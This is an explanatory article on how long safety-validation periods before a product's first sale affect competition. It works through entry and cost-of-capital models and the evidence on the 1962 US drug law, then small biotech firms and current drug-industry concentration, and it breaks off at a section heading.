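# How long safety validation before the first sale affects competition, from drugs and aircraft to frontier AI

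## How a long wait before the first sale can favour established firms

Many products have to pass safety tests before anyone may sell them. In the United States, a drug maker cannot market a prescription medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, an aviation authority's approval of the design, before its airliner can enter ordinary commercial service. Even without a legal bar, a maker may be unable to sell a product until customers trust it. Few people, for example, will ride in a driverless taxi until its operator can show that it rarely crashes. The validation period is the time between having a working product and being allowed, or able, to sell it. It can last from a few weeks to more than ten years, during which the maker spends money and earns nothing from the product.

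Economists have argued for half a century about whether long waits before the first sale protect incumbents, the companies already selling in a market, against entrants, the companies trying to start selling there. If they do, safety rules raise concentration, the share of a market's sales or new products held by a few companies. Proposals to make governments test the most capable AI models before release have revived the argument. Several mechanisms could protect incumbents, some much more than others, while other forces work against incumbents.

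### Pre-revenue products and pre-revenue companies

A product or a company is "pre-revenue" if it has not yet earned anything. A large drug maker with a new medicine in trials has a pre-revenue product, but income from its older medicines pays for the trials. A start-up running the same trials is a pre-revenue company. It has to raise all its money from investors, over several rounds, and if they lose patience in year six, it closes, however good the medicine is.

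Odouard, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* that only 13 of the 91 innovative biologics the FDA approved between 2017 and 2023 came from venture-backed start-ups that had kept ownership from the beginning of development to approval. Biologics are medicines made from living cells or their products. The nine companies that made those 13 drugs had raised a median of $304.1 million per approved drug, including money for drugs that failed, with a range from $143.9 million at Stemline Therapeutics to about $2.2 billion at argenx. Stemline took a little over four years from first trial to approval, and Gamida Cell took more than twelve.

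Some of the nine firms still ran into financial trouble after approval. Gamida Cell filed for bankruptcy about a year after its drug reached the market. A private equity firm bought Bluebird bio for $29 million in 2025, after the company had raised about $1.8 billion and won four approvals. The sample excludes start-ups that ran out of money during their trials, so it understates the risk of a long wait.

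### A fixed cost and the sales that must cover it

The cost of proving a product safe hardly depends on how many units the maker will sell. A $1 billion test programme adds $10 to the cost of each unit for a company that sells 100 million of them, and $1,000 for a company that sells one million. An established firm usually expects to sell more, because it already has distributors, a sales force and customers. It can also spread some of the cost over several products by reusing staff and test facilities from one application to the next.

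When a patent limits the selling period, a longer wait before the first sale leaves less time to sell. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* assumes a 20-year patent, approval in year eight and another year before insurers or health services agree to pay, which leaves eleven years of sales to recover the whole outlay.

A fixed cost of this kind also limits how many companies a market can hold. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) gives the standard treatment. A sunk cost is money that a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. Spending on safety tests is almost entirely sunk, since a company cannot sell a half-finished trial of a failed product. Let S be the total that customers spend and F the sunk cost that each firm pays to enter. With N equal firms, each receives S/N in sales, and competition leaves each a profit margin of 1/N of the price. Each firm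 therefore earns S/N² before counting its entry cost. Firms keep entering while S/N² covers F, so the number of firms is √(S/F), rounded down.

If S is 100 and F is 4, the market supports five firms, because each earns 4 and a sixth would cut that to 2.8. If F is 25, it supports only two, because a third would cut each firm's earnings to 11.1. The price is also higher with fewer firms. In the model, it is N/(N − 1) times the cost of making the product, so a product that costs $1 to make sells for $1.25 with five sellers and $2 with two.

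Sunk cost has to rise fourfold to halve the number of firms, because that number is inversely proportional to the square root of sunk cost. The effect on customers also depends on the size of the market. If market size S is 10,000, raising sunk cost F from 4 to 25 cuts the number of firms from 50 to 20, and few customers would notice.

The formula depends on strong assumptions, some of which Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, restate:

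- Customers spend the same total whatever the price.
- All firms sell the same thing at the same unit cost, and each chooses how much to make taking its rivals' output as given (economists call this Cournot competition).
- Every firm pays the same F, which technology or a rule fixes in advance.
- Firms know S and F before they enter.

Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, finds that across a wide family of models, bigger markets have more firms, while higher sunk costs or fiercer price competition reduce the number. The size of the effect varies much more between models. If sunk cost rises eightfold, the number of firms falls by almost two thirds in Sutton's formula and by half in a model where each firm competes mainly with its nearest neighbours. In a third model, where customers' tastes vary at random, it can fall by close to seven eighths. Predicting how many companies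 will survive a given validation cost therefore involves choosing a model, even if the choice is unstated.

### Dearer capital and the price of time

Money spent on testing in year one has to earn a return for every year until sales begin. The capitalised cost of a product is the money spent plus the return that investors could have earned on it in the meantime. If a company spends at a steady rate of c dollars a year for T years, and its investors require a return of r, then

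capitalised cost = c × (e^(rT) − 1) / r

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The table applies this to spending of $100 million a year. The rates and sums are illustrative.

| Length of wait | Money spent | Capitalised at 8% | at 9% | at 12% | at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $8.3m | $8.36m | $8.36m | $8.38m | $8.40m |
| 2 years | $200m | $217m | $219m | $226m | $246m |
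| 8 years | $800m | $1,121m | $1,172m | $1,343m | $1,977m |

Expensive capital handicaps an entrant only when the wait before the first sale is long. Over eight years, the same work costs about $1.98 billion for a company that pays 20% a year for capital and about $1.12 billion for one that pays 8%. Over one month, the two costs differ by about 0.5%.

Spending before the wait also matters. If a company has already spent $500 million building the product when testing starts, that sum grows over eight years to about $950 million at an 8% cost of capital and about $2.48 billion at 20%, even if the tests cost nothing. In the drug industry, an average of $198 million spent before human trials becomes $615 million once capitalised, while $361 million spent later, on the trials, becomes only $626 million, according to FDAnews' *Biotechnology Development Costs Top $1.2 Billion Per Product*.

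The most cited estimate for drugs in general, from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), is $1,395 million spent per approved drug, counting failures, which becomes $2,558 million at a 10.5% return. The return forgone while waiting makes up about 45% of the larger figure. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, which builds its figures from trial contracts, puts the clinical phase at $117.4 million per candidate, about a third of the $339.3 million in DiMasi's data. The dispute is mostly about the money spent, which waiting then multiplies by a factor that depends on the length of the wait and the rate of return.

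The illustration's gap in the cost of capital, 8% for the established firm against 20% for the entrant, is near the wide end of the estimates. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* uses 9% for pharmaceutical companies and 12% for biotechnology companies. *Sustainable rare diseases business and drug access* gives 11% to 14%, after inflation, for small and medium biotech firms. Among the older estimates collected in *Cost of Capital for Pharmaceutical, Biotechnology, and Medical Device Firms* (Harrington 2012), one from the late 1980s was 10.3% after inflation for 14 larger drug companies and 14.1% for seven small ones. Gaps of that size make an eight-year wait 15% to 20% more expensive for the small firm, compared with 76% in the illustration. Venture investors do ask for far more, between 18% and 48% depending on the stage of the company, according to a survey reproduced in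 *Risk and Return*. But part of that return makes up for the other companies in the portfolio that fail, so applying such a rate to a cost that already includes failures would count them twice.

Whether a cancer drug works has nothing to do with the stock market, so an investor who holds many drug companies can diversify that risk away and should demand little extra return for it. *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* therefore treats the market risk of early-stage biotech firms as a puzzle. Harrington attributes it to the years of future spending that a young firm has committed to. This commitment works like debt, so the firm's value reacts more strongly to any change in what the finished drug would be worth. Investors also want compensation for holding shares that they cannot easily sell. Lo and Thakor (2021) review research linking such frictions to a funding gap, in which worthwhile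 therapies receive less money than they need.

In the entry model, a modest difference in the cost of capital changes who enters some markets but not others. If customers spend $20 billion over the life of the product, valued at the date of first sale, and three firms are already in the market, a fourth would earn $1.25 billion. That covers the eight-year cost for a company that pays 8% or 9% for capital, but not for one that pays 12% or 20%. If customers spent $25 billion, the fourth firm would earn $1.56 billion, enough for a start-up paying 12% to enter too.

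### Familiarity with the regulator

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator with no favourites still approves established firms sooner.

The agency in the model wants to protect its reputation for safety, and it permanently loses some of that reputation if it approves a dangerous product. Test results arrive over time and make its estimate of the danger more precise. Because waiting provides more information, the agency delays approval even after the product seems worth approving on balance. It requires a safety margin, which shrinks as its uncertainty falls. A product's danger has two parts, one specific to the product and one common to everything the firm makes. The agency learns about the common part from the firm's earlier applications, so it starts with less uncertainty, and requires a smaller margin, when it reviews a new product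 from a firm that has submitted many.

If the agency's uncertainty (its variance, in statistical terms) is v when testing starts, then after t years of tests it is 1/(1/v + t/σ²), where σ² measures how noisy the results are. Suppose σ² is 1, uncertainty about the product contributes 1 to v, and uncertainty about an unknown firm adds another 1. Reducing the variance to 0.25 then takes three and a half years for the unknown firm and three years for a firm that the agency knows perfectly, even though their products are equally safe. The decision rule in Carpenter's model is more complicated than a fixed target, but the advantage has the same source.

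Familiarity can even help a firm with a somewhat worse safety record than average, if the review is fairly short. Carpenter also finds an advantage for whoever comes first with a treatment for a disease. Patients who have no treatment press the agency hard, and that pressure drops once a first drug reaches them, so later drugs wait longer. The largest gap in waiting time is between the first drug and the second. Carpenter expects large firms to gain most from this because they can afford to enter new fields early, although a start-up can also be first in the model. Unlike real firms, those in the model do not choose how many products to submit. There is evidence that the FDA did decide faster on drugs from familiar firms.

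An established company can survive a late product, but the same delay can put a start-up out of business if its investors were counting on a particular date.

### An unclear standard

A company may know roughly what tests cost without knowing which tests the regulator will accept. Pindyck (2009), in *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, explains why this kind of uncertainty acts like an additional cost of entry. In his example, demand next year will rise or fall by an equal amount with equal odds. A firm that waits can enter only if demand has risen. A firm that enters now gives up that option, so the option's value is part of the cost of entry. With a 10% discount rate and demand that can move 30% either way, the full sunk cost is 1.42 times the direct sunk cost. If demand can move by less than 5%, there is no extra cost, because the firm would lose more by waiting a year than the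 information is worth.

Pindyck's uncertainty concerns demand, but the reasoning carries over to rules. Suppose a product will bring in $1.1 billion, and proving it safe will cost either $0.5 billion or $1.5 billion, depending on a test that the regulator will settle next year. A company that commits itself now can expect to gain $0.1 billion on average. One that waits, and goes ahead only if the cheap test wins, can expect about $0.27 billion in today's money. So it waits. (A company that could start now and drop out halfway would lose less, so the figures exaggerate somewhat.)

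When the standard is unclear, established firms have a smaller advantage than people often assume, because their next product faces the same uncertainty as an entrant's. Their advantages are that they have been through the process before and have income from existing products while the regulator decides.

### Selling while rivals wait

That income can be large. Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year and two firms serve them. In the entry model, each firm earns $2.5 billion a year before its sunk costs, and a third firm would cut that to $1.11 billion. Each year the third firm spends in validation is therefore worth about $1.4 billion to each of the other two, and an eight-year wait is worth about $11 billion to each, ignoring interest.

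Sums like these give incumbents a reason to favour a rule they have already met. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, whom Carpenter quotes, observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the US limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, presumably because the cost kept newcomers out. An incumbent can profit from a wait it never asked for, so this kind of benefit does not by itself show regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage.

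Incumbents also have less incentive than entrants to develop a new product, because some of its revenue would replace revenue from their existing products. This is one reason entrants sometimes go through a long validation period that a richer company does not start.

### Forces that help entrants

Without an official test, buyers who cannot judge safety for themselves rely on names they know. If every firm must earn the same approval, an unknown firm can use it as evidence that its product is safe. This works only if applicants can fail, because buyers would otherwise go back to relying on familiar names. Carpenter cites an official estimate from 1995 that the FDA turned down 40% to 50% of new drug applications. Approval helps unknown firms most where harm is rare or slow to appear, because buyers then learn little about safety from their own experience.

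A small company can also sell itself, or license its product, to an established company that has the income to finish the tests, as is now common in the drug industry. Sales then become concentrated in the few companies that buy or license the products, though many laboratories still develop new ones.

Rules can also reduce the burden on small firms through exemptions or lower fees. In the market with S = 100 and F = 25, which has two firms, three more could enter if newcomers faced a sunk cost of only 4. But buyers would get less assurance about the newcomers' products, and a firm just under the size limit would have a reason not to grow.

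*The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium* models firms that first decide whether to enter and then how much to make. If firms can recover their fixed costs by leaving, the model allows a wide range of outcomes, including some with very few firms. Counterintuitively, the more of the cost is sunk, the more of these outcomes with few firms are ruled out. A firm that has already spent its money has no reason to let incumbents drive it out, because it would recover nothing by leaving, and incumbents know this. This result holds for a given level of cost and does not cancel the effect of raising that cost.

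### Measuring concentration and finding its cause

For equal firms, the simplest measure of concentration is 1/N, where N is the number of firms. Ford and Stern use this measure, which gives 0.2 for five firms and 0.5 for two. Real firms are rarely equal, so economists more often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Five firms with 20% each still score 0.2, but if one has 80% and the others 5% each, the score is 0.65, higher than for two equal firms. The same index can be calculated for new products instead of sales. Where small firms invent and large firms sell, new products can be spread across many firms while sales are concentrated in a few.

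A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean harm. In Polo's account of markets with unequal firms, if one strong firm's costs fall while a fringe of small firms just breaks even, the strong firm expands and some of the small ones leave, but total output and price do not change. Mankiw and Whinston's *Free entry and social inefficiency* showed that free entry can also bring in too many firms, because a newcomer takes some of its sales from rivals but still has to pay the full cost of setting up. In the example with S = 100 and F = 4, five firms enter, but the combined gain to customers and firms is highest with three, even though customers alone do best with five.

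Markets can concentrate without any safety rule, so it is hard to tell how much of an industry's concentration a rule caused. Ford and Stern describe how, once a market is big enough, firms start to compete by spending on research or advertising. The cost of keeping up then rises with the size of the market, and the number of firms stops growing or falls. In their simulation, customers still gain because quality rises faster than price. A regulated industry where research is expensive would probably have concentrated to some extent anyway. A rule may also coincide with a scientific slump, a merger wave or a recession, and legislators often act because something in the industry has already gone wrong.

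A comparison of the same industry before and after a rule cannot separate these. It needs a second group that the rule did not affect, and the two groups should have followed similar trends beforehand. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes an example from another field, a study of US states that shortened the terms of the commissioners who regulate electricity and other utilities. In those states, the share of utilities facing a formal review of their prices fell from about 64% in 1982 to roughly 5% in 1990, a drop of 59 points. But it also fell in states that kept long terms, from about 57% to 25%. Only the difference between the two drops, around 26 points, can be due to the change in terms, and even that is significant only at the 10% level. Commissioners on short terms may also review less because they are still learning the job, which the study did not rule out.

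In a study of a safety rule, the comparison group might be another country or a similar class of products that the rule did not cover. The study has to run long enough, because products already in testing when the rule begins can keep reaching the market for years and hide its effect. If the rule did change competition, the change should be larger where the rule added more time or cost. It also helps to know whether small firms lost ground because they stopped starting projects or because they sold the ones they had.

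A rule that favours large firms is not proof that they captured the regulator, since Carpenter's neutral agency favours them too. To distinguish capture from neutrality, he proposes comparing approval times for large and small firms, then comparing them again among firms with similar numbers of past applications. If large firms' advantage shrinks or disappears in the second comparison, the agency's familiarity with them explains it better than their influence does.

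## Drugs: small firms' research after the 1962 US law

In October 1962 the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which lengthened the validation period for new prescription drugs. Within about a decade, economists were measuring the effect on research, and some concluded that small companies had lost much more than large ones.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 already required a safety review. A company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing an application unless the FDA objected. Officials could also hold a drug back by asking for more data, according to the FDA's own history. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, did this with thalidomide, a sedative that Canada and 20 European and African countries had approved. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* describes how Kelsey resisted pressure from the applicant until reports linked the drug to severe birth defects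 in thousands of European children.

The scandal revived a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had struggled to interest Congress in. The resulting law changed the rules in several ways:

- A company must prove that its drug works, as well as that it is safe. The text of *Public Law 87-781* (1962) asks for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.
- Before testing a drug on people, a company must send the FDA its animal results and its plan for the human trials, which the FDA can forbid or halt.
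- No drug reaches the market by default. The law gave the FDA 180 days to review an application and made its approval a condition of sale.
- The FDA controls the claims in drug advertisements, and companies must report harmful side effects.

Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old rules. Congress added the requirement to prove effectiveness, which greatly increased the number of tests, in response to a different complaint, that companies were selling drugs that did not work.

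### Longer tests and more failures

The FDA did not keep to the 180-day limit. Its average time to approve a new drug rose from seven months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967 on, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. They extended estimates from a doctoral dissertation and call the data crude. They estimate that the whole path from first spending to first sale grew from two and a half years in the mid-1950s to eight years in the early 1970s. Slower review accounts for 20 of the 66 extra months, and longer development for the rest.

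One industry estimate put the cost of developing a new drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. The longer wait before sale widened the gap. If companies spent the money evenly over four years in 1962 and eight years in 1972, and investors wanted a 10% annual return, the cost including that return was about $1.5 million in 1962 and $17.6 million in 1972.

More drugs also failed. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market. Of the drugs that 15 large firms proposed for human trials between 1963 and 1967, only 7.1% had won approval by April 1974. At that rate, a company testing one drug has a 7% chance of success, while a company testing ten has about a 52% chance of at least one success. At the 1950s rate, those chances were 33% and 98%. The higher failure rate therefore hurt a company with one project proportionally more than a company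 with many, even before counting the cost of trials.

### Fewer drugs from fewer companies

In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* ("ethical" drugs are prescription drugs), Grabowski and Vernon counted new chemical entities, which are compounds that no company had sold as a drug before. They measured each company's output of new drugs by adding up those drugs' sales in their first three years.

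| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs launched | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies launching at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Share of new-drug output from the four leading innovators | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| Share of new-drug output from the four largest companies | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Share of all drug sales held by the four largest companies | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

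Total new-drug output fell from $1,220 million in 1957–61 to $727 million in 1967–71. Based on the shares in the table, new drugs from the four largest companies brought in about $293 million in the first period and $354 million in the last, while output from all other companies fell 60%, from about $927 million to $373 million.

The four largest companies pulled ahead in new products only in the last period, at least five years after the law, which fits the long delay between starting to develop a drug and selling it. By 1971, new products had become more concentrated, but the four companies' share of all drug sales had barely changed.

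Part of the fall from 51 companies to 23 would be expected even if the law treated all companies alike, because they launched only a third as many drugs. With only 76 drugs in the last period, a few best-sellers could have produced much of the rise in the largest companies' share. Grabowski and Vernon had no comparison group for these shares, so the table cannot show how much the shares would have changed without the law.

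They do suggest that the largest companies coped better partly because they could sell abroad while they waited for approval at home. Of the new drugs launched in Britain in 1960–62, 57 came from American laboratories, and only six of these reached the US market later than the British one or never reached it. In 1972–74 it was 18 of 28. US law banned the export of drugs that the FDA had not yet approved, so a company needed a foreign factory to sell its drug abroad before approval. Each of the eight leading innovators of 1967–71 had factories in at least eight foreign countries. A small company could license its drug to a foreign one instead, but finding a partner and agreeing terms reduced the gain.

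### How much of the fall the law caused

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect on new drugs in 1973. Grabowski explains in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) that Peltzman assumed companies launch new drugs in response to demand, with a delay. Peltzman fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962, then compared its predictions for later years with actual launches. The rate of launches had more than halved, and he attributed the whole shortfall from the predictions to the law. His method cannot separate the law's effect from that of other changes on the research side after 1962, such as in the difficulty of finding new drugs.

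Martin Baily had tried in 1972 to separate the law's effect from that of used-up research opportunities. His model related the number of new drugs per research dollar to the law and to the number of drugs launched over the previous seven years, a stand-in for used-up opportunities. The model implied that the law alone had raised the research cost of a new drug 3.8 times. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the estimated effect of used-up opportunities vanished and that of the law rose to more than ninefold. Because the estimate changed so much, it is a poor guide to the size of the law's effect.

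Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the United States with Britain, where companies also spent heavily on research and had access to the same scientific discoveries. Britain introduced a safety review before sale in 1963, but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until its Medicines Act took effect in 1971. For each country, they counted the drugs discovered in its own laboratories and launched there, then divided by research spending about five years earlier.

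| New drugs per $1 million of research (1963 dollars) | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in America without the law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, and other causes nearly tripled it. A regression on annual data assumed that US productivity would otherwise have declined at the British rate, about 15% a year, and found an additional one-off drop that made each drug cost 2.3 times as much. Versions that used the FDA's approval times or allowed for increasing development times gave figures as low as 1.8.

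Grabowski and colleagues argue that the true effect was probably larger than they estimated. Britain's rules also tightened in the 1960s, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet the American rules. Both would have lowered British productivity, but they counted all of that decline as unrelated to regulation. They also could not fix a weakness in the British figures, which include only two years before the law, so one unusually good or bad year could shift the result.

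All of the extra American decline had occurred by 1962–66, when productivity was 77% lower than in 1960–61, compared with 43% lower in Britain. After that, British productivity fell faster. Companies had begun work on most of the drugs launched in 1962–66 before the law passed, so either the law stopped many projects midway or something else reduced American companies' productivity at the same time.

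Two further comparisons suggest that the law was the cause. British productivity fell by 58% between 1966–70 and 1970–74, when the Medicines Act took effect, while the American figure fell by 26%. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the two countries and found that the United States lagged much further behind in heart drugs than in antibiotics. The law's new requirement to prove that a drug works is probably easier to meet for antibiotics, which would explain the smaller lag.

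### The rival explanations

Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in the mid-1970s, argued that the discoveries of the 1950s had exhausted the easier opportunities. He pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, France and West Germany. Grabowski replied that those countries had tightened their own rules too. American companies also made 38% to 47% of drug sales in Britain, so a decline in American research would reduce launches there as well. Still, research productivity in Britain fell threefold, so exhausted opportunities or some other worldwide cause may explain more of the decline than the law does.

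The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that thalidomide had made doctors slower to prescribe new drugs and companies more afraid for their reputations. He argued that research would have shrunk even if the FDA had done nothing. Thalidomide was on sale in Britain, so this caution should have affected Britain at least as much, and the comparison with Britain removes most of its effect. The comparison does not remove thalidomide's effect on the FDA, which became stricter about safety in the same years. The estimated doubling of cost therefore measures the whole change in American regulation, not only the 1962 law.

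Scientific progress had also made toxicity tests more thorough and expensive, and companies might have adopted them to protect themselves from lawsuits even if no law had required them. British companies had access to the same tests, so the comparison with Britain also takes this explanation into account.

Peltzman's evidence weighs against the remaining argument, that the missing drugs were not worth having. From the sales of new drugs as doctors gained experience with them, and from the judgements of hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, Peltzman concluded that at most about 10% of new drugs before 1962 had been ineffective, and that the proportion was about the same afterwards. Each new drug also won about 0.1% of prescriptions in both periods, which is hard to explain if the law had mainly removed weak products.

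The FDA maintained that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Grabowski was unconvinced, partly because the agency had produced four different counts of important drugs between 1971 and 1974. From 1957–61 to 1966–70, the total fell by 46%, 28%, 30% or 9%, depending on the count. New drugs of every kind fell by about two-thirds over a similar span, so the FDA was probably right that lesser drugs made up much of the loss, even if few of them were useless. A modest improvement or another option can still matter to patients. Wardell judged that Britain had gained more from having new drugs sooner than it had lost through their side effects.

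### Which companies lost

Before the law, large companies may have had no research advantage. William Comanor found that large drug companies got less out of their research than smaller ones in 1955–1960. Vernon and Gusen (1974), in *Technical Change and Firm Size*, found the reverse for 1965–1970. Part of this apparent reversal comes from the difference in method, because Vernon and Gusen also found large companies ahead, by a smaller margin, when they applied their own model to 1955–1960. The widening of that lead after the law fits Grabowski and Vernon's figures.

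The most direct evidence comes from *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990). Thomas ranked American drug companies by research spending and again used British productivity trends to estimate what would have happened without the FDA's rules. The smaller companies suffered "devastating" losses of research productivity, while the largest had moderate losses. The largest companies apparently gained overall, because weaker competition raised their sales by more than enough to offset their research losses.

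This result matches what the entry model predicts when sunk costs rise, but it depends on British trends being a good guide for American companies of every size. If small American companies relied more than large ones on the minor new drugs of the 1950s, the end of that boom would have hurt them more even without the law. Peltzman's 10% is an industry average, so it does not show whether small companies sold more than their share of the ineffective drugs.

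The economist David Schwartzman estimated that research on drugs launched between 1966 and 1972 earned 6.6% a year before tax, down from 22.8% in the early 1960s, so more profitable research does not explain the largest companies' gain either. If he and Thomas are both right, those companies gained mainly because fewer new rivals took sales from their products.

### Faster approval without favouritism

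A law can help the largest companies without being meant to. In Carpenter's model, even a neutral agency approves drugs from familiar companies sooner. This is a counterexample to the economist George Stigler's advice to deduce a regulation's real purpose from its effects. The model does not rule out capture, which could add to the advantage of familiarity.

In the model, the agency approves a drug as soon as

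estimated danger ≤ δA − (S² / 2σ²) × F″

where A is the benefit to the agency of approving the drug, which grows with the number of patients who want it and how well they organise, and δ is the rate at which the agency discounts the future. The second term is the safety margin. S is the agency's uncertainty about the danger, σ² is the noise in the test results, and F″ measures how much the agency stands to gain from resolving that uncertainty.

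Because S is squared, doubling the uncertainty quadruples the margin if the rest of the term stays the same. In the previous section's example, the agency starts with twice as much uncertainty about an unknown company's drug as about a familiar company's. The unknown company's margin is four times as large at the start, but only 1.8 times as large after one year of tests and 1.3 times after three. A neutral regulator therefore favors familiar companies most when it has little evidence about the product itself.

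Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested these ideas on 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Most earlier studies had covered only approved drugs, but this one also included drugs that the FDA had rejected, that companies had withdrawn, or that were still under review. Including them almost doubled the estimated effect of company size. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from companies with annual sales above $13.4 billion, compared with 15% of those from the smallest companies. In the model, a company with no sales waited about two years longer for approval than one with $43 billion in sales.

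Familiarity explained a large part of this gap. Companies with six more past applications than average waited about three months less. Once the model included past applications and mergers, the estimated effect of size fell by about half. Carpenter and colleagues attribute 30% to 55% of the large companies' advantage to familiarity alone, and up to 70% to familiarity combined with early entry into a disease market and pressure from organised patients.

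The researchers found little sign of regulatory capture. Foreign companies, which cannot legally contribute to US election campaigns, won approval about two months sooner than American ones. Companies founded earlier waited longer, so a record of applications helps, rather than age itself. Spending on lobbying made no consistent difference once the model included past applications, but this test is weak because the researchers had lobbying figures only for the late 1990s and applied them to the whole period.

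The 70% figure is also fragile. The effect of arriving early in a disease market disappeared in a model comparing drugs within the same broad disease category. The models with the fullest disease data cover only 184 drugs. In another model, which controlled for company age, foreign ownership, politics and disease category, the estimated effect of company size was as large as in the model without controls.

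A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and required faster reviews in return. Allowing for past applications and mergers removed about 63% of the estimated effect of company size before the law and about 7% afterwards, although large companies kept almost the same advantage. Familiarity therefore seems to explain much of that advantage in the 1980s but little of it in the 1990s, when large companies may have had better drugs, better applications or some other advantage.

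Even for the earlier years, the study cannot fully separate two reasons why past applications might matter: the FDA gets to know the company, or the company learns how to deal with the FDA. Carpenter and colleagues lean towards the first, partly because past applications count for more after a merger, when the FDA has to judge a new combination of companies whose staff already know its procedures. The distinction matters to an entrant because it can hire people who have dealt with the FDA, but hiring them does not give it a record of its own.

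### What became of the small companies' projects

Review time is only part of the validation period. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may gain much of their advantage earlier, when other companies abandon drugs during trials. Their data do not include drugs that never reached the FDA. The study also starts 17 years after the 1962 law, so it does not show how the FDA treated small companies in the 1960s.

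There is some evidence that companies consider review time when choosing projects. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, compared 171 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005 with 4,621 drugs in development in 2006. Where the FDA had taken three months longer to review drugs for a disease, companies had on average one fewer drug for it in development. Difficult diseases may both slow reviews and deter companies. The study adjusted for difficulty using the length of the application documents, which is a rough measure. It also did not separate small companies from large ones.

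Nobody has established which provision of the 1962 law hurt small companies most. The requirement to prove effectiveness raised the cost of trials, the new control over trials let the FDA intervene much earlier, and the end of automatic approval lengthened the final wait for a decision. All of these changes took effect within a short period, so the comparison with Britain measures their combined effect.

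It is also unclear how many small companies stopped doing research and how many sold or licensed their drugs to larger ones. Grabowski and Vernon's table shows who launched each drug, so it would look much the same in either case. If small companies were selling or licensing their drugs, the rule did less damage to the supply of new ideas than the table suggests. The drop in launches per research dollar shows that the United States did lose drugs, but not which companies had been working on them. Small biotechnology companies did later return in large numbers, while proof of effectiveness was still required for sale.

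## Drugs: how small companies came back

US law still requires drug makers to prove that a new drug works, and the wait before the first sale has not shortened. Development took as long in 2025 as at any time in the past decade, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials and sells data to the drug industry. Hall (2026), in *2025 Pharma Statistics*, puts the average time from discovery to launch at ten years. Small companies invent most drugs today, even though Thomas found that the rules of the 1960s harmed small companies' research the most.

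### Who invents, who applies and who sells

The IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025) counts a company as small if it spends less than $200 million a year on research and has less than $500 million in revenue. Small companies originated 68 of the new drugs launched worldwide in 2005–2009, or 43.5%. In 2020–2024 they originated 258 out of 394, or 65% (58% without the drugs launched only in China). Other companies' total also rose, from about 88 to 136, so small companies added to the supply of new drugs rather than just replacing other companies' drugs. The share varies a lot from year to year, and in 2024 small companies originated 85% of US launches, according to Drug Store News.

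A larger company often owns a drug by the time it is ready for sale. Small companies filed the applications for 126 (46%) of the 273 new drugs launched in the United States in 2020–2024.

Other counts give small companies a larger share at approval, mostly because they define "small" more loosely. Evaluate's *Biotech Sponsors Dominate 2024 FDA Approvals* credits biotech companies with almost two thirds of that year's approvals. Van Arnum's *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation* (2025) found that companies outside the top 20 by sales won 19 of the 28 approvals for chemically made drugs up to mid-November 2025. But those companies include Vertex and UCB, both among the 46 multinationals in Hall's dataset.

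Sales are more concentrated than invention. Hall estimates that the 20 largest companies had 67% of world prescription sales in 2025. The share of the 15 largest rose from 53.1% in 2015 to 59.9%. Hall's database once covered 109 companies, and mergers have reduced them to 46.

By the usual measures, though, the industry as a whole is not concentrated. Eli Lilly, the largest company, has 5.3% of sales. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from Hall's figures, is between 0.026 and 0.030, about the same as for 35 companies of equal size. The four largest companies have just under 20% of world sales, and the four largest in 1967–71 had 26% of US sales.

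Sales can be more concentrated within a single group of drugs, where patients and doctors make their choices. Sales of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, reached $75.8 billion in 2025. Eli Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound made up 48% of that and Novo Nordisk's Ozempic and Wegovy 41%, so the index for that market is about 0.40 or higher.

### From patent to partner

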